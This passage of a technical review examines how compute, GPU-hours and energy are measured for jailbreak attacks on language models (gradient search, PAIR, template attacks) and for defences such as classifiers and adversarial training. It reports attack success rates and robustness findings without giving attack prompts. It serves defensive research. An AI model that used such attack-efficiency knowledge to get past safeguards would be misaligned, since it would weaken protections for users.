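| Tulu3 RLVR | 494.1 (58%) | 83.4 (78%) | 27.3 (88%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 (98%) | 18.2 (99%) | 8.5 (100%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 196.6 (79%) | 36.7 (96%) | 14.9 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 482.0 (67%) | 48.3 (94%) | 23.2 (93%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (28%) | 37.6 (96%) | 24.2 (83%) |
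| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 233.3 (63%) | 59.1 (74%) | 29.4 (84%) |

The Tulu3 model was hardest to break after SFT, and later training stages made it easier to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO overfits to data with few adversarial examples and that RLVR's rewards can weaken refusals, but they didn't test either explanation.

They also point to the gradient-search results for DPO and RLVR, where the ASR is the same but RLVR takes about 11 TFLOPs more, which they read as a notably higher barrier. The 95% confidence intervals are ±24 TFLOPs for DPO and ±20 TFLOPs for RLVR, so the difference could easily be chance.

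On HarmBench, the compute used by gradient search rose 20-fold between the 0.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, while the compute used by the template attack rose only 2.8-fold, from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs. After ten steps, the template attack still succeeded on 94% of requests against the 7B model, compared with 73% for gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger model size gives strong protection against compute-intensive attacks but little against less intensive ones.

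Safety training by reinforcement learning had mixed effects. On HarmBench, the template attack needed 24.5 TFLOPs to reach a 50% success rate against the SafeRL model and 21.2 against the original, although the final success rates were within three percentage points of each other. Against PAIR, the original model was more robust at low compute and the SafeRL model at higher compute. Gradient search reached 50% against the SafeRL model at 189 TFLOPs but never reached it against the original.

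The JailbreakBench results show the same reversal, with the ASR of gradient search rising from 28% to 63% after the extra safety training. The proposed explanation is that the training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, while gradient search finds strings of tokens unlike anything in that data. This is plausible, but a comparison of one pair of models isn't enough to establish it.

The SafeRL model's protection also varied by type of request, which a single average would not show. For the template attack on HarmBench, reaching 50% risk took about five times as much compute for harassment and bullying, the category that required the most, as for cybercrime, which required the least. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, the template attack raised risk more per TFLOP on the SafeRL model than on the original.

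Models rank almost identically on the two sets of requests, with rank correlations of at least 0.96 for each attack and measure. Some JailbreakBench requests come from HarmBench, however, so the replication is not fully independent. Ehghaghi and colleagues also note that an automated judge can make mistakes, that some answers may have been cut short, and that every success counts equally however harmful the answer is. They didn't test attacks that adapt to a defence, and they expect such attacks to lower the estimates of robustness.

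### The 59.3-TFLOP result

By the formula, the search in one GCG step on an 8B model takes about 210 TFLOPs. The reported compute to 50% risk against the Tulu3 base model is 59.3, less than a third of a step. The appendices don't explain the gap, and other numbers in the paper narrow it but don't close it.

The result for the smallest model suggests that the totals include the judge's compute. A 250-token exchange with a 0.5B target takes only 0.25 TFLOPs, so ten steps of the template attack would take 2.5 TFLOPs, but the reported compute to 50% risk is 8.2 TFLOPs. The total must therefore include some compute that doesn't depend on the target's size, most likely the judge's.

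A judge call of 32 TFLOPs would be far too large to fit, but the real calls were probably shorter. The judge's input included at most 1,000 characters of the request and 1,500 of the response. Adding the instructions and a verdict of up to 64 tokens brings a call to at most about 1,000 tokens, or 16 TFLOPs.

This is still more than 8.2, so the calculation must involve something else. The curve may start at zero and rise in a straight line to the first measured point. If every request succeeds at the first step, the line crosses 50% at half that step's compute. The JailbreakBench results for the base model closely fit this explanation. The template attack's average efficiency is 0.0549 per TFLOP, or one success per 18.2 TFLOPs, about twice the 9.0 TFLOPs it takes to reach 50% risk. An 8B target's response and a judge call of about 900 tokens would together take 18 TFLOPs.

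For gradient search, the same reading gives about 118 TFLOPs for the first step. Subtracting 18 for the response and the judge leaves 100 for the search, less than half of the formula's 210. Cached prefixes or shorter candidates might explain the gap, since processing 48 tokens per candidate instead of 100 would close it, but Ehghaghi and colleagues don't report any such adjustment. Scaling Beyer and colleagues' costs to 128 candidates would put the search at 84 TFLOPs.

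In the pseudocode, the judge checks the response to the first prompt before the attack refines anything. On a model that complies immediately, gradient search should therefore involve no search and use about as much compute as the template attack. Either the totals include a search at the first step, or many requests went on to later steps. Anyone with the released code could find out which by logging the FLOPs of the search, the response and the judge separately for a single step.

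The gap makes it uncertain how much more arithmetic gradient search takes than the template attack on the base model, though it almost certainly takes more. The reported figures give a ratio of 6.4. If the search took 210 TFLOPs and everything else were unchanged, the ratio would be about 12.

Counting operations also changes the comparison between model sizes. If each judge call takes about 14 TFLOPs, a template step takes only 1.2 times as much compute on the 7B model as on the 0.5B model, because the judge uses most of the compute at both sizes. A gradient-search step takes about seven times as much. Dividing the reported increases, 2.8-fold for the template attack and 20-fold for gradient search, by these ratios leaves factors of about 2.3 and 2.7. Most of the difference between the two increases would then come from the compute per step, and much less from how well the larger model resists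 each attack.

Beyer and colleagues try to avoid this problem by dividing FLOPs by the target's parameter count when they compare models. That works well when the target does almost all the arithmetic. Dividing the template attack's totals this way would make the 7B model look about five times easier to break than the 0.5B one, although the attack succeeded slightly less often on the 7B model. Reporting separate figures for the target and the judge avoids both errors.

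### Curves fitted to attack results

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also compares attacks by the FLOPs they use. It covers four approaches across several model families and sizes: optimising the prompt, refining it with an attacker model, selecting from many samples, and genetic search, which combines and mutates earlier prompts.

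For each attack, they fitted a saturating exponential to the success score as compute increased. Such a curve rises steeply at first and then levels off. A simple version is

success = a · (1 − e^(−b · C))

where C is compute, a is the ceiling and b determines how quickly the attack approaches it. Two attacks can then differ in how far they get, in how fast they get there, or in both.

Attacks that rewrite prompts in ordinary language tended to use compute more efficiently than attacks that optimise them, which agrees with Ehghaghi and colleagues' results for PAIR and GCG. To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared both kinds of update from the same starting state, and the rewriting attacks made better progress. The rewritten prompts also had both high success and high stealth. Attacks typically elicited misinformation more easily than other harmful content, so an attack's apparent efficiency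 depends on the mix of requests.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) gives some support for fitting smooth curves. In its experiments, the success rate rose steadily with attack compute, against both undefended models and models trained on adversarial examples.

Extending a smooth curve beyond the data is still risky. Under a saturating exponential, each equal increase in compute closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Feng and colleagues' curve for repeated sampling rises much more slowly at high compute budgets, but the two curves can look alike over a short range. A fitted ceiling below 100% may therefore mean only that the remaining requests need more compute than anyone has tried.

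## Measuring GPU-hours and energy

Researchers can estimate an attack's FLOPs even years later, but they have to record GPU-hours and energy while the experiment runs, because both depend on what the machines did. GPU-hours are easy to record accurately, but energy is harder to measure because the sensors built into most machines cover only some of the equipment and can miss part of what that equipment does.

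### Logging GPU-hours

On a shared cluster, a program called the job scheduler assigns machines to users. It normally records when each job started and ended and how many GPUs it held, which is all the calculation needs:

GPU-hours = number of GPUs reserved × hours from start to end

GPU-hours include all the time a job has a GPU reserved, even while it loads a model or waits for a commercial API to reply, because nobody else can use the GPU during that time. They exclude time in the queue, when the job hasn't reserved a GPU yet. A job that reserves four GPUs for five hours and uses only one of them has taken 20 GPU-hours. Its five GPU-hours of busy time belong on a separate line, so that anyone repeating the experiment can see that one GPU would be enough.

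The log should also give the exact GPU model, the number of GPUs per job, the memory on each and the power limit. Memory determines how many prompts a GPU can process at once, and NVIDIA sells some models, such as the A100, in more than one memory size. Administrators can lower a GPU's power limit, and researchers rarely think to check it. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a 27B language model on a server with two GPUs whose limits could go up to 600 watts each. When the model handled one request at a time, limits of 400, 500 and 600 watts all gave about 48 tokens per second. At 300 watts the speed fell by a factor of 3.1, so the same job would have taken about three times as many GPU-hours.

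### From power readings to kilowatt-hours

To measure a GPU's energy use, software reads its power at regular intervals, multiplies each reading by the time since the last one and adds up the results. With power in watts and time in seconds, dividing the sum by 3.6 million gives kilowatt-hours. The GPU is only one part of the machine, and the machine is only one part of the data centre, so the full calculation is

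energy = (GPU energy + host energy) × PUE

The host is everything else in the machine, including its main processors, memory, fans and power supply. Suppose a GPU averages 300 watts for two hours and its share of the host's power averages 200 watts. The GPU uses 0.6 kWh, and its share of the host's energy is 0.4 kWh. With a PUE of 1.2, the total is 1.2 kWh, twice what the GPU's own sensor would measure.

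If researchers don't know the PUE, they can set it to 1.0 and say so. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026) does this, and warns that actual energy use may differ from the reported figures.

Some GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have used, so researchers can measure a run by subtracting the starting total from the final one. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter because its power readings were one-second averages, too coarse for short bursts of text generation. According to *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), data-centre GPUs have the counter, but the workstation and consumer cards in most academic labs don't. Its measuring software uses power samples where there is no counter and records "None" where there are no readings. It stores the method beside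 every energy figure and never accepts a zero as a measurement. That is a good rule for any log, since a failed sensor could otherwise make an attack appear to use no energy.

### What the GPU's sensor misses

Most modern NVIDIA GPUs pass their current through a resistor with a very small, known resistance. A chip measures the voltage across the resistor and calculates the power. Software can read the result through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) or through nvidia-smi, a command-line program built on NVML.

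Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested these readings on more than 70 GPUs, using a program that switched between high and low power at controlled intervals. On the 20 or so GPUs they had physical access to, they also placed a meter between the power supply and the card and sampled it 5,000 times a second. At steady power, most readings were within about 5% of the meter's. NVIDIA's documentation listed an accuracy of within 5 watts, but 5% of a 700-watt GPU's power is 35 watts. The error on each card was nearly proportional to its power, so comparisons between two programs on the same card are reliable. If one card reads 5% high and another reads 5% low, the sensors alone could produce a difference of about 10% between them.

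Fluctuating power is harder to measure. The A100's reading updates every 100 milliseconds but averages only the last 25, so it misses three quarters of the running time. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, while its default reading is an average over one second. On an A100, the reported power for one program lasting about a third of a second ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on when the sensor sampled it.

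Yang and colleagues then measured nine real workloads, including image recognition and language processing. Running each workload once and using the uncorrected nvidia-smi readings gave an average energy error of 39%. They cut this to 5% by repeating each workload 32 times or for at least five seconds, running four trials with random delays between them, and correcting for the sensor's slow start. On the A100 they also inserted short pauses so that the sensor would sample different parts of the workload.

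An attack that runs for hours gives the sensor many chances to sample every phase, so the error in its total should be closer to the 5% than to the 39%. The larger error is a risk when measuring a single judge call or one step of GCG. The energy counter doesn't remove this risk. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* calls the counter exact for its purpose, but *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), which describes a system for speeding up GPU programs, warns that naive use is unreliable on the A100 and H100 because the sensor behind the counter misses most of the running time.

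The software that records power readings can also miss samples. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) trained 500 image-recognition models using one GPU in a four-H100 machine, with a calibrated meter connected to the machine's power supplies. Their script was meant to call nvidia-smi ten times a second, but in 39% of epochs (passes through the training data) it collected ten readings or fewer, although an average epoch lasted nearly 12 seconds. The correlation between nvidia-smi and the meter was only 0.64 for single epochs, but 0.99 for complete training runs. In a smaller follow-up, reading NVML directly gave a correlation of 0.99 even for single epochs. Researchers should therefore read NVML directly and check that the number of samples matches the length of the run.

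*Optimizing CUDA like a Human* subtracts the power that its A100 drew when idle, about 77 watts, to isolate the energy that the program added. That makes sense for comparing two versions of a program, but it would understate an experiment's energy use, because the GPU was drawing those 77 watts for the experiment too. The log should give the total energy and also the idle power, in case anyone wants to subtract it.

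NVML also reports one energy figure for the whole card. If an attacker model and a judge share a GPU, or two users do, the reading can't show how much energy each used. Running the attacker and the judge separately on a sample of requests would help estimate each one's share of the total. If the other user is a stranger, an honest report would give the card's total and note that the card was shared.

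### The rest of the machine

Luo and colleagues measured their whole server with its built-in sensors while the model worked as an agent, fixing software bugs by writing code and running tests. Average power was 1,406 watts:

| Component | Watts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two GPUs | 785 | 56% |
| Two main processors | 333 | 24% |
| Memory | 14 | 1% |
| Fans, power conversion and other parts | 274 | 19% |

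Across all of Luo and colleagues' workloads, the GPUs' own readings missed 41% to 45% of the server's energy. A researcher with this machine would have to multiply GPU energy by 1.7 to 1.8 to get server energy. The server has two large processors for only two GPUs, so the factor would probably be lower on a machine with more GPUs per processor. Luo and colleagues had no external meter to check the total.

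Kocher and colleagues found that their four-GPU machine drew 783 watts more at idle than the sensors for the GPUs, processors and memory reported, and 941 watts more when a stress test kept the processors and memory busy. A fixed allowance for the host is therefore an approximation. It works better when the load is steady. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) found that GPU readings on two machines tracked an external meter almost perfectly, with a constant difference for the host.

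A researcher who can borrow a power meter for an afternoon can measure the whole machine's power at idle and during a typical part of the attack, subtract the GPU readings, and add the remaining watts to the GPU readings from later runs. This allowance should be in watts rather than a percentage of GPU power, because fans and CPUs don't slow down in proportion when the GPUs do less.

### Tracking tools and their errors

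The first widely used tool, the ML Emissions Calculator of 2019, took the user's hardware, running time and location as inputs and assumed constant power. In 2020 Henderson and colleagues published *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of Machine Learning*, along with experiment-impact-tracker, a Python library that sampled power while an experiment ran. Carbontracker, from the same year, also sampled power during training, but could predict the energy of a whole run after monitoring only some of its epochs. Fischer (2025) recounts in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* that experiment-impact-tracker received little further development and that CodeCarbon, a similar library, soon overtook it.

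CodeCarbon is still maintained. pepy.tech, which tracks downloads of Python software, lists version 3.3.3, released on 22 November 2026. Volunteers do most of the work, according to CodeCarbon's website. The site also offers EcoLogits, a tool that estimates the energy used by calls to commercial models. The older version 2.7.1 still made up 30% of CodeCarbon's recent downloads, so a record needs the version number as well as the tool's name.

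When it can, CodeCarbon reads GPU power through NVML and processor power through similar sensors. Otherwise, it looks up the chip's thermal design power (TDP), the heat its cooling system is designed to remove, and assumes the chip draws half that much power (*The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED*, 2026). One CodeCarbon figure may therefore be measured and another guessed, so researchers should check the tool's output to see which they have.

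Fischer tested CodeCarbon 3.0.1 on a workstation with an RTX 4090 GPU. The workstation was plugged into a cheap household energy meter, and a camera recorded the meter's display at the start and end of each run. The test covered 30 image classifiers, for two minutes each, and 20 language models, for 15 minutes each, with three runs of every configuration. CodeCarbon's estimates followed the general pattern of the meter readings but were consistently 20% to 30% too low. Estimates from thermal design power (TDP) and running time ranged from 40% too low for large models to 40% too high for small ones. Errors were much larger when the models ran on the CPU alone.

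Results on other machines vary. In *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), CodeCarbon reported between 80% and 102% of the energy that wall meters recorded, and Carbontracker between 64% and 85%. On Kocher and colleagues' H100 machine, the largest error from CodeCarbon's assumptions was 10.3%, and calibrating the missing power with test runs reduced it to between 6.6% and 8.9%. The 10.3% error may be this low partly by luck. CodeCarbon estimated memory power at 3 watts per 8 GB, or 750 watts for the machine's 2,000 GB, which is probably far too much for the memory but close to the roughly 800 watts that the sensors missed elsewhere.

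*The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) argues that CodeCarbon underestimates energy use consistently, so comparisons between methods remain sound. This holds for large differences, but if CodeCarbon reports 80% of one method's energy and 70% of another's, two methods that use the same amount will appear to differ by 14%. Comparing a filter that runs on the main processor with one that runs on a GPU is even riskier.

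### A published estimate, factor by factor

When nobody has measured power, researchers can still estimate energy from GPU-hours. Thomassen (2026), in *Mapping the Schedule × Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training*, does this for 1,345 training runs of small language models on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona:

2,020 H100 GPU-hours × 0.600 kW × 1.30 × 1.08 ≈ 1,702 kWh

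The 0.600 kW is an assumed average power per GPU, the factor of 1.30 adds 30% for the host, and 1.08 is the data centre's design PUE. Only the hours were recorded, by the job scheduler.

The paper lists about 580 GPU-hours for the first phase, 1,320 for the second and 10 for preliminary tests. These add up to 1,910, which is 110 fewer than the reported total. Rounding or unlisted runs could explain the gap. The first-phase figure looks plausible, since 580 GPU-hours over 720 runs on four GPUs each is about 12 minutes per run, within the reported range of roughly 3 to 25 minutes. This sort of check also catches the common mistake of counting hours per machine as hours per GPU.

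Thomassen publishes every assumption so that readers can substitute their own. Changing one factor at a time gives:

| Factor | Published value | Alternative | Energy with the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU-hours | 2,020 | 1,910, the sum of the listed parts | 1,609 kWh |
| Power per GPU | 600 W | 700 W, the H100's TDP | 1,985 kWh |
| Power per GPU | 600 W | 420 W, 60% of TDP | 1,191 kWh |
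| Power per GPU | 600 W | 305 W, the most Kocher and colleagues saw on a single H100 | 865 kWh |
| Host share | 30% | 79%, from Luo and colleagues' server | 2,343 kWh |
| PUE | 1.08 | 1.58, an industry average for 2020 | 2,489 kWh |

The 60% comes from *Position: Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that GPUs draw 60% to 80% of TDP when there are no measurements. Its formula multiplies GPU-hours, average power and PUE but omits the host's energy use, and would give 1,309 kWh here. Two papers' energy figures for the same experiment could differ by 30% only because one left out the host.

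Power per GPU is the weakest assumption. Thomassen's models had between 3 million and 350 million parameters, and small models often can't use an H100's full capacity. Kocher and colleagues trained image models, so their 305 watts may not apply here, but it shows how far below its TDP an H100 can run. A PUE of 1.58 is unlikely for a supercomputer with direct hot-water cooling.

The factors also depend on one another. A host that draws 200 watts per GPU adds 33% when the GPU draws 600 watts, but 66% when it draws 305, so low GPU power usually goes with a high host share. With a 79% host share, the estimate is 1,191 kWh at 305 watts per GPU and 2,343 kWh at 600 watts. A range of about 1,200 to 2,300 kWh is therefore more realistic than a figure as precise as 1,702 kWh. The supercomputer has software that measures each job's energy, and Thomassen recommends that follow-up work record the software's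 readings from the start.

Converting energy to carbon adds another assumption. Thomassen multiplies 1,702 kWh by 132 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kWh, the figure for Spain's grid in 2025, to get 225 kg. An accounting method that credited the centre with a contract for renewable electricity would give 17 to 84 kg. The figure that Kocher and colleagues use for the German grid, 381 grams per kWh, would give about 650 kg. In *Green Recommender Systems*, Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a smart plug to measure experiments on recommendation algorithms and found that location alone could change the carbon footprint 12-fold.

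A carbon figure is of little use without the grid intensity, location, year and accounting method. If any of these is missing, it is better to report only kilowatt-hours. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* leaves out carbon because all its experiments ran in one region, so a carbon figure would only have multiplied the energy by a constant.

### From FLOPs to GPU-hours

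Utilisation connects the arithmetic an attack performs with the time it takes:

GPU-hours = FLOPs / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet and depends on numerical precision. For NVIDIA's L40, Enskat and Wiesner list 90.5 trillion operations per second at 32 bits and 181 trillion at 16 bits. The L40S that Ehghaghi and colleagues used is a faster version, with a 16-bit peak of about 362 trillion.

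We can use this figure to estimate the utilisation in their experiments. A GCG run covered 200 requests with up to ten steps each, or at most 2,000 steps in total. By the earlier formula, a step against an 8B model takes about 214 TFLOPs for the search and the response, plus up to 16 for a short judge call, so the whole run takes at most 460,000 TFLOPs. The longest GCG runs took about ten GPU-hours, or 36,000 seconds, so they averaged at most about 12.8 trillion operations per second, which is 3.5% of the peak.

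On the same assumptions, a run of the template attack takes at most 40,000 TFLOPs. Over one GPU-hour, that is 11 trillion operations per second, or 3.1% of the peak. Both percentages are upper limits, because requests that succeed early need fewer steps. GCG's parallel search ought to keep the GPU busier, but there is hardly any difference in these rough figures. The GPU-hours also include loading models and other work with little arithmetic, and the run times are approximate.

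A FLOP-based estimate assuming a reasonable 40% utilisation would have given 0.9 GPU-hours for the GCG run, which actually took ten. FLOPs are a poor basis for deciding how much machine time to reserve unless someone has first timed a few steps.

Attacking a smaller model reduces GPU-hours less than it reduces FLOPs. A GCG step against a 0.5B model takes about 29 TFLOPs including the judge, roughly an eighth of the figure for an 8B model. But the shortest GCG runs, presumably those against the smallest model, took about three GPU-hours, nearly a third as long as the longest runs.

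### Equal arithmetic, unequal time and energy

To generate a token, a GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory. When it generates only one response at a time, it does so little arithmetic with each weight that most of its arithmetic units sit idle, waiting for more weights to arrive. Generating 20 responses at once lets it use each weight 20 times per fetch, so each response takes much less GPU time for the same amount of arithmetic.

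Enskat and Wiesner measured this effect in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. When an L40 processed one text at a time, its utilisation averaged 0.4% and its power averaged 200 watts. With 128 texts at a time, utilisation rose to 31.8% but power rose only to 315 watts. The GPU therefore used more than 40 times as much energy per operation when it processed texts one at a time. Generating text one token at a time uses the arithmetic units even less than these training runs did.

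Luo and colleagues' server used about 29.8 joules per output token when it solved mathematics problems one at a time. With up to about 20 conversations in progress at once, the same model on the same machine used 0.92 joules per output token, or 32 times less. Average power was about 1,400 watts in both cases. The agent used 58 joules per token because it worked on one task at a time, read an ever longer history, and left the GPUs waiting while it ran tests.

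Batching should also affect the GPU-hours and energy that attacks use. Best-of-N can send a hundred variations of a prompt in one batch. Each PAIR prompt depends on the last response, so PAIR can fill a batch only by working on many requests in parallel. On a researcher's own GPUs, two attacks with equal FLOPs could therefore differ tenfold or more in GPU-hours and energy, and much of the difference would come from how somebody wrote the code. A record should include how many prompts ran at once.

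The "GPU utilisation" that nvidia-smi displays is the share of time in which the GPU was running any program, however little arithmetic it performed, so a high figure can hide a low rate of computation. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, utilisation was 40% to 55% on NVIDIA GPUs that were doing about 1% of their peak arithmetic, and 100% throughout on an AMD GPU. Researchers who include a utilisation figure in a compute record need to state what it measures.

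### When energy adds to GPU-hours

An energy figure calculated by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed power draw adds no new information about the experiment. Thomassen's 1,702 kWh is useful for environmental accounting, but it can't show that one training run was more efficient than another, because it uses the same 0.84 kWh for every GPU-hour.

Measuring energy may add little to GPU-hours if all the methods ran on the same type of GPU. On an L4, a small data-centre card, Enskat and Wiesner recorded 63 watts when processing one text at a time and 70 watts with 128, so energy was nearly proportional to time. On an L40, power ranged from 200 to 315 watts, a factor of 1.6. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, GCG took at least three times as many GPU-hours as either of the other two attacks, so measuring energy would be unlikely to change the order. If the L40's figures are a rough guide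 to the L40S, the GPU alone used 2 to 3 kWh in a ten-hour GCG run and 0.2 to 0.3 kWh in a one-hour run of the template attack.

Measuring energy can also add little information beyond the token count. When Luo and colleagues let their model reason at length before answering, it wrote 21% to 75% more tokens per problem, but the energy per token changed by less than 1%.

Energy is worth measuring when power draw varies, because GPU-hours don't capture that variation. Runs on an L4 and an H100 can be compared in kilowatt-hours but not in GPU-hours. Wegmeth and colleagues found that the carbon footprint of the same experiments varied by up to a factor of ten between computers. Power also varies a lot during attacks on agents. In Luo and colleagues' test, the two GPUs together drew about 800 watts while the model was generating and 150 watts while it waited for its tools, but the CPUs stayed busy.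 CPU work, such as running an agent's tools or a simple text filter, isn't included in a count of busy GPU-hours. Lowering a power limit can also save energy while slowing a job. With four requests arriving per second, Luo and colleagues' server was slower at a 300-watt limit than at 400 watts but used slightly less energy per token, so the better setting depends on whether a researcher compares GPU-hours or energy.

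## Accounting for the cost of a defence

A defence has fixed and marginal costs, as an attack does, but its marginal cost can apply to every request, including the great majority that nobody meant as an attack. A defence may also make users wait longer, and it will probably refuse some harmless requests. Its total computation is

total cost = training + requests served × added cost per request

A compute record needs to list delay and wrongful refusals separately, because there is no agreed rate for converting them into FLOPs or money. A filter that has to read a whole answer before the user sees any of it may use little computation but still cause a long wait. A small percentage of wrongful refusals can also be a large number, since 0.1% of a billion requests is a million.

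### Training once or filtering every request

Suppose a developer wants to protect an 8B model. Retraining it to resist attacks takes 500 million TFLOPs but adds no compute to later requests, because the model stays the same size. The developer could instead train a 1B filter with only 10 million TFLOPs, but the filter has to read every request and answer. If a request and its answer average 1,000 tokens in total, the filter adds 2 TFLOPs per request to the 16 that the 8B model uses.

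| Requests served | Retraining, millions of TFLOPs | Filter, millions of TFLOPs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 500 | 12 |
| 100 million | 500 | 210 |
| 245 million | 500 | 500 |
| 1 billion | 500 | 2,010 |

A service with ten million requests a day reaches the break-even point in under 25 days, after which retraining uses less compute overall than the filter. With one million requests a day, it takes about eight months. By then the developer may have released a new model and had to repeat the retraining, while the old filter might still work. The formula should therefore count only the requests served before the developer replaces the defence.

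The comparison is also fair only if both defences stop the same attacks and refuse the same number of harmless requests. If they don't, the defence that uses less compute may not be the better one.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic trained on examples a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One filter reads the user's input. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway, so users can start reading before the answer is complete. The paper reports that together the filters increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the model's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

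Sharma and colleagues calculated the 23.7% from API prices. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The exchanges averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. They then priced the guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the classifiers, which they built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, assuming that the classifiers' fixed instructions were cached.

We can roughly reproduce the figure by assuming prices per million tokens of $3 for input and $15 for output on Sonnet, and $0.80 and $4 on Haiku. At these prices, the guarded model costs 6.7 cents per exchange and the classifiers 1.6 cents, an overhead of 23.8%. For an exchange with 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, the overhead falls to 9%, because the classifiers read the answer at the low input price while the guarded model writes it at the high output price. A percentage overhead is therefore hard to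 interpret without the average token counts. The figure also leaves out any delay, the training of the classifiers and the $95,000 that Anthropic paid to outside testers.

The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic describes the increase as not statistically significant in its summary of the work. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry-related questions, which an average over all traffic would hide.

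Neither figure applies to the earlier prototype, which an estimated 183 active testers attacked for about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) without finding a universal jailbreak. That prototype used larger classifiers and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The system with the 23.7% compute overhead was tested with automated attacks that used questions about chemical weapons. These attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without classifiers. Quoting the thousands of hours of testing beside the 23.7% therefore combines the robustness of one system with the compute overhead of another.

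### The cheaper version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems, including a rebuilt version of the earlier pair. The "exchange classifier" reads each answer together with the question that prompted it. The cascade screens all traffic with a small classifier and sends about 10% of it to a larger one. The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already produced while writing its answer.

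| System | Running cost relative to the earlier pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier pair | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A probe takes almost no computation. In the paper's example, a probe on a 27B model needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token, while a separate 4B classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The larger classifier accounts for nearly all of the production system's computation, even though it runs only on the traffic the probe flags, about 5.5% of the total. If the probe flagged 20% of traffic, as it might on a service for chemists, the system would need nearly four times as much computation.

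These figures depend heavily on the baseline. The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the earlier pair, which is also the baseline for the 3.5% figure. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead relative to the guarded model at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Some of the reduction came from better engineering. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but updating the larger classifier had already produced a threefold reduction by itself.

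Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was an increase over an unguarded model, and it was measured on different traffic and under different rules from the 0.05%. The rebuilt pair had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the like-for-like fall is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The evidence for better robustness is weaker than the evidence for lower compute use. If the production system were as vulnerable as the earlier pair, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would still have a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Results also depend heavily on the testers. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade that gave answers as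 detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, researchers attack a model, add the attacked examples to its training data with the correct answers, train it again, and repeat. The method therefore uses compute both to search for attacks and to train the model.

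In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In each round, they ran the GCG attack on 200 new examples and then trained on 1,000 examples. The attack ran for eight steps per example in the first round and 64 by the last. If GCG tried 128 candidates per step, even the first round's search would take about 210,000 forward passes, while the training would take the equivalent of 3,000. Caching would shorten many of the search's passes, but the search probably still took most of the compute.

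Howe and colleagues report that adversarial training for spam detection, using 0.001% of the pretraining compute, cut an attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10%. The attack used a millionth of the pretraining compute per example. For the largest model, the adversarial training took about 210,000 TFLOPs. This is a small amount, but it made the model resistant to one kind of attack on one yes-or-no task, so it's a poor guide to how much compute it would take to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests.

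Whether larger models take less effort to defend depends on how that effort is measured. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more FLOPs. An early account of the work, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, warns that smaller models would need many more rounds for a comparison at equal compute. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalyses the data with defence compute as a share of pretraining compute. Larger models needed a smaller share to bring the ASR under 10% on all three tasks it lists. Training against a weaker attack that tries random tokens did not bring the ASR under 10% for a model of any size.

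Howe and colleagues also disclose a bug that sometimes undercounted FLOPs when they evaluated the largest model on several GPUs. The same number of attack steps should use the same share of pretraining compute at every model size, so they scaled the undercounted figure up to match. Anyone who logs FLOPs automatically could run a similar check.

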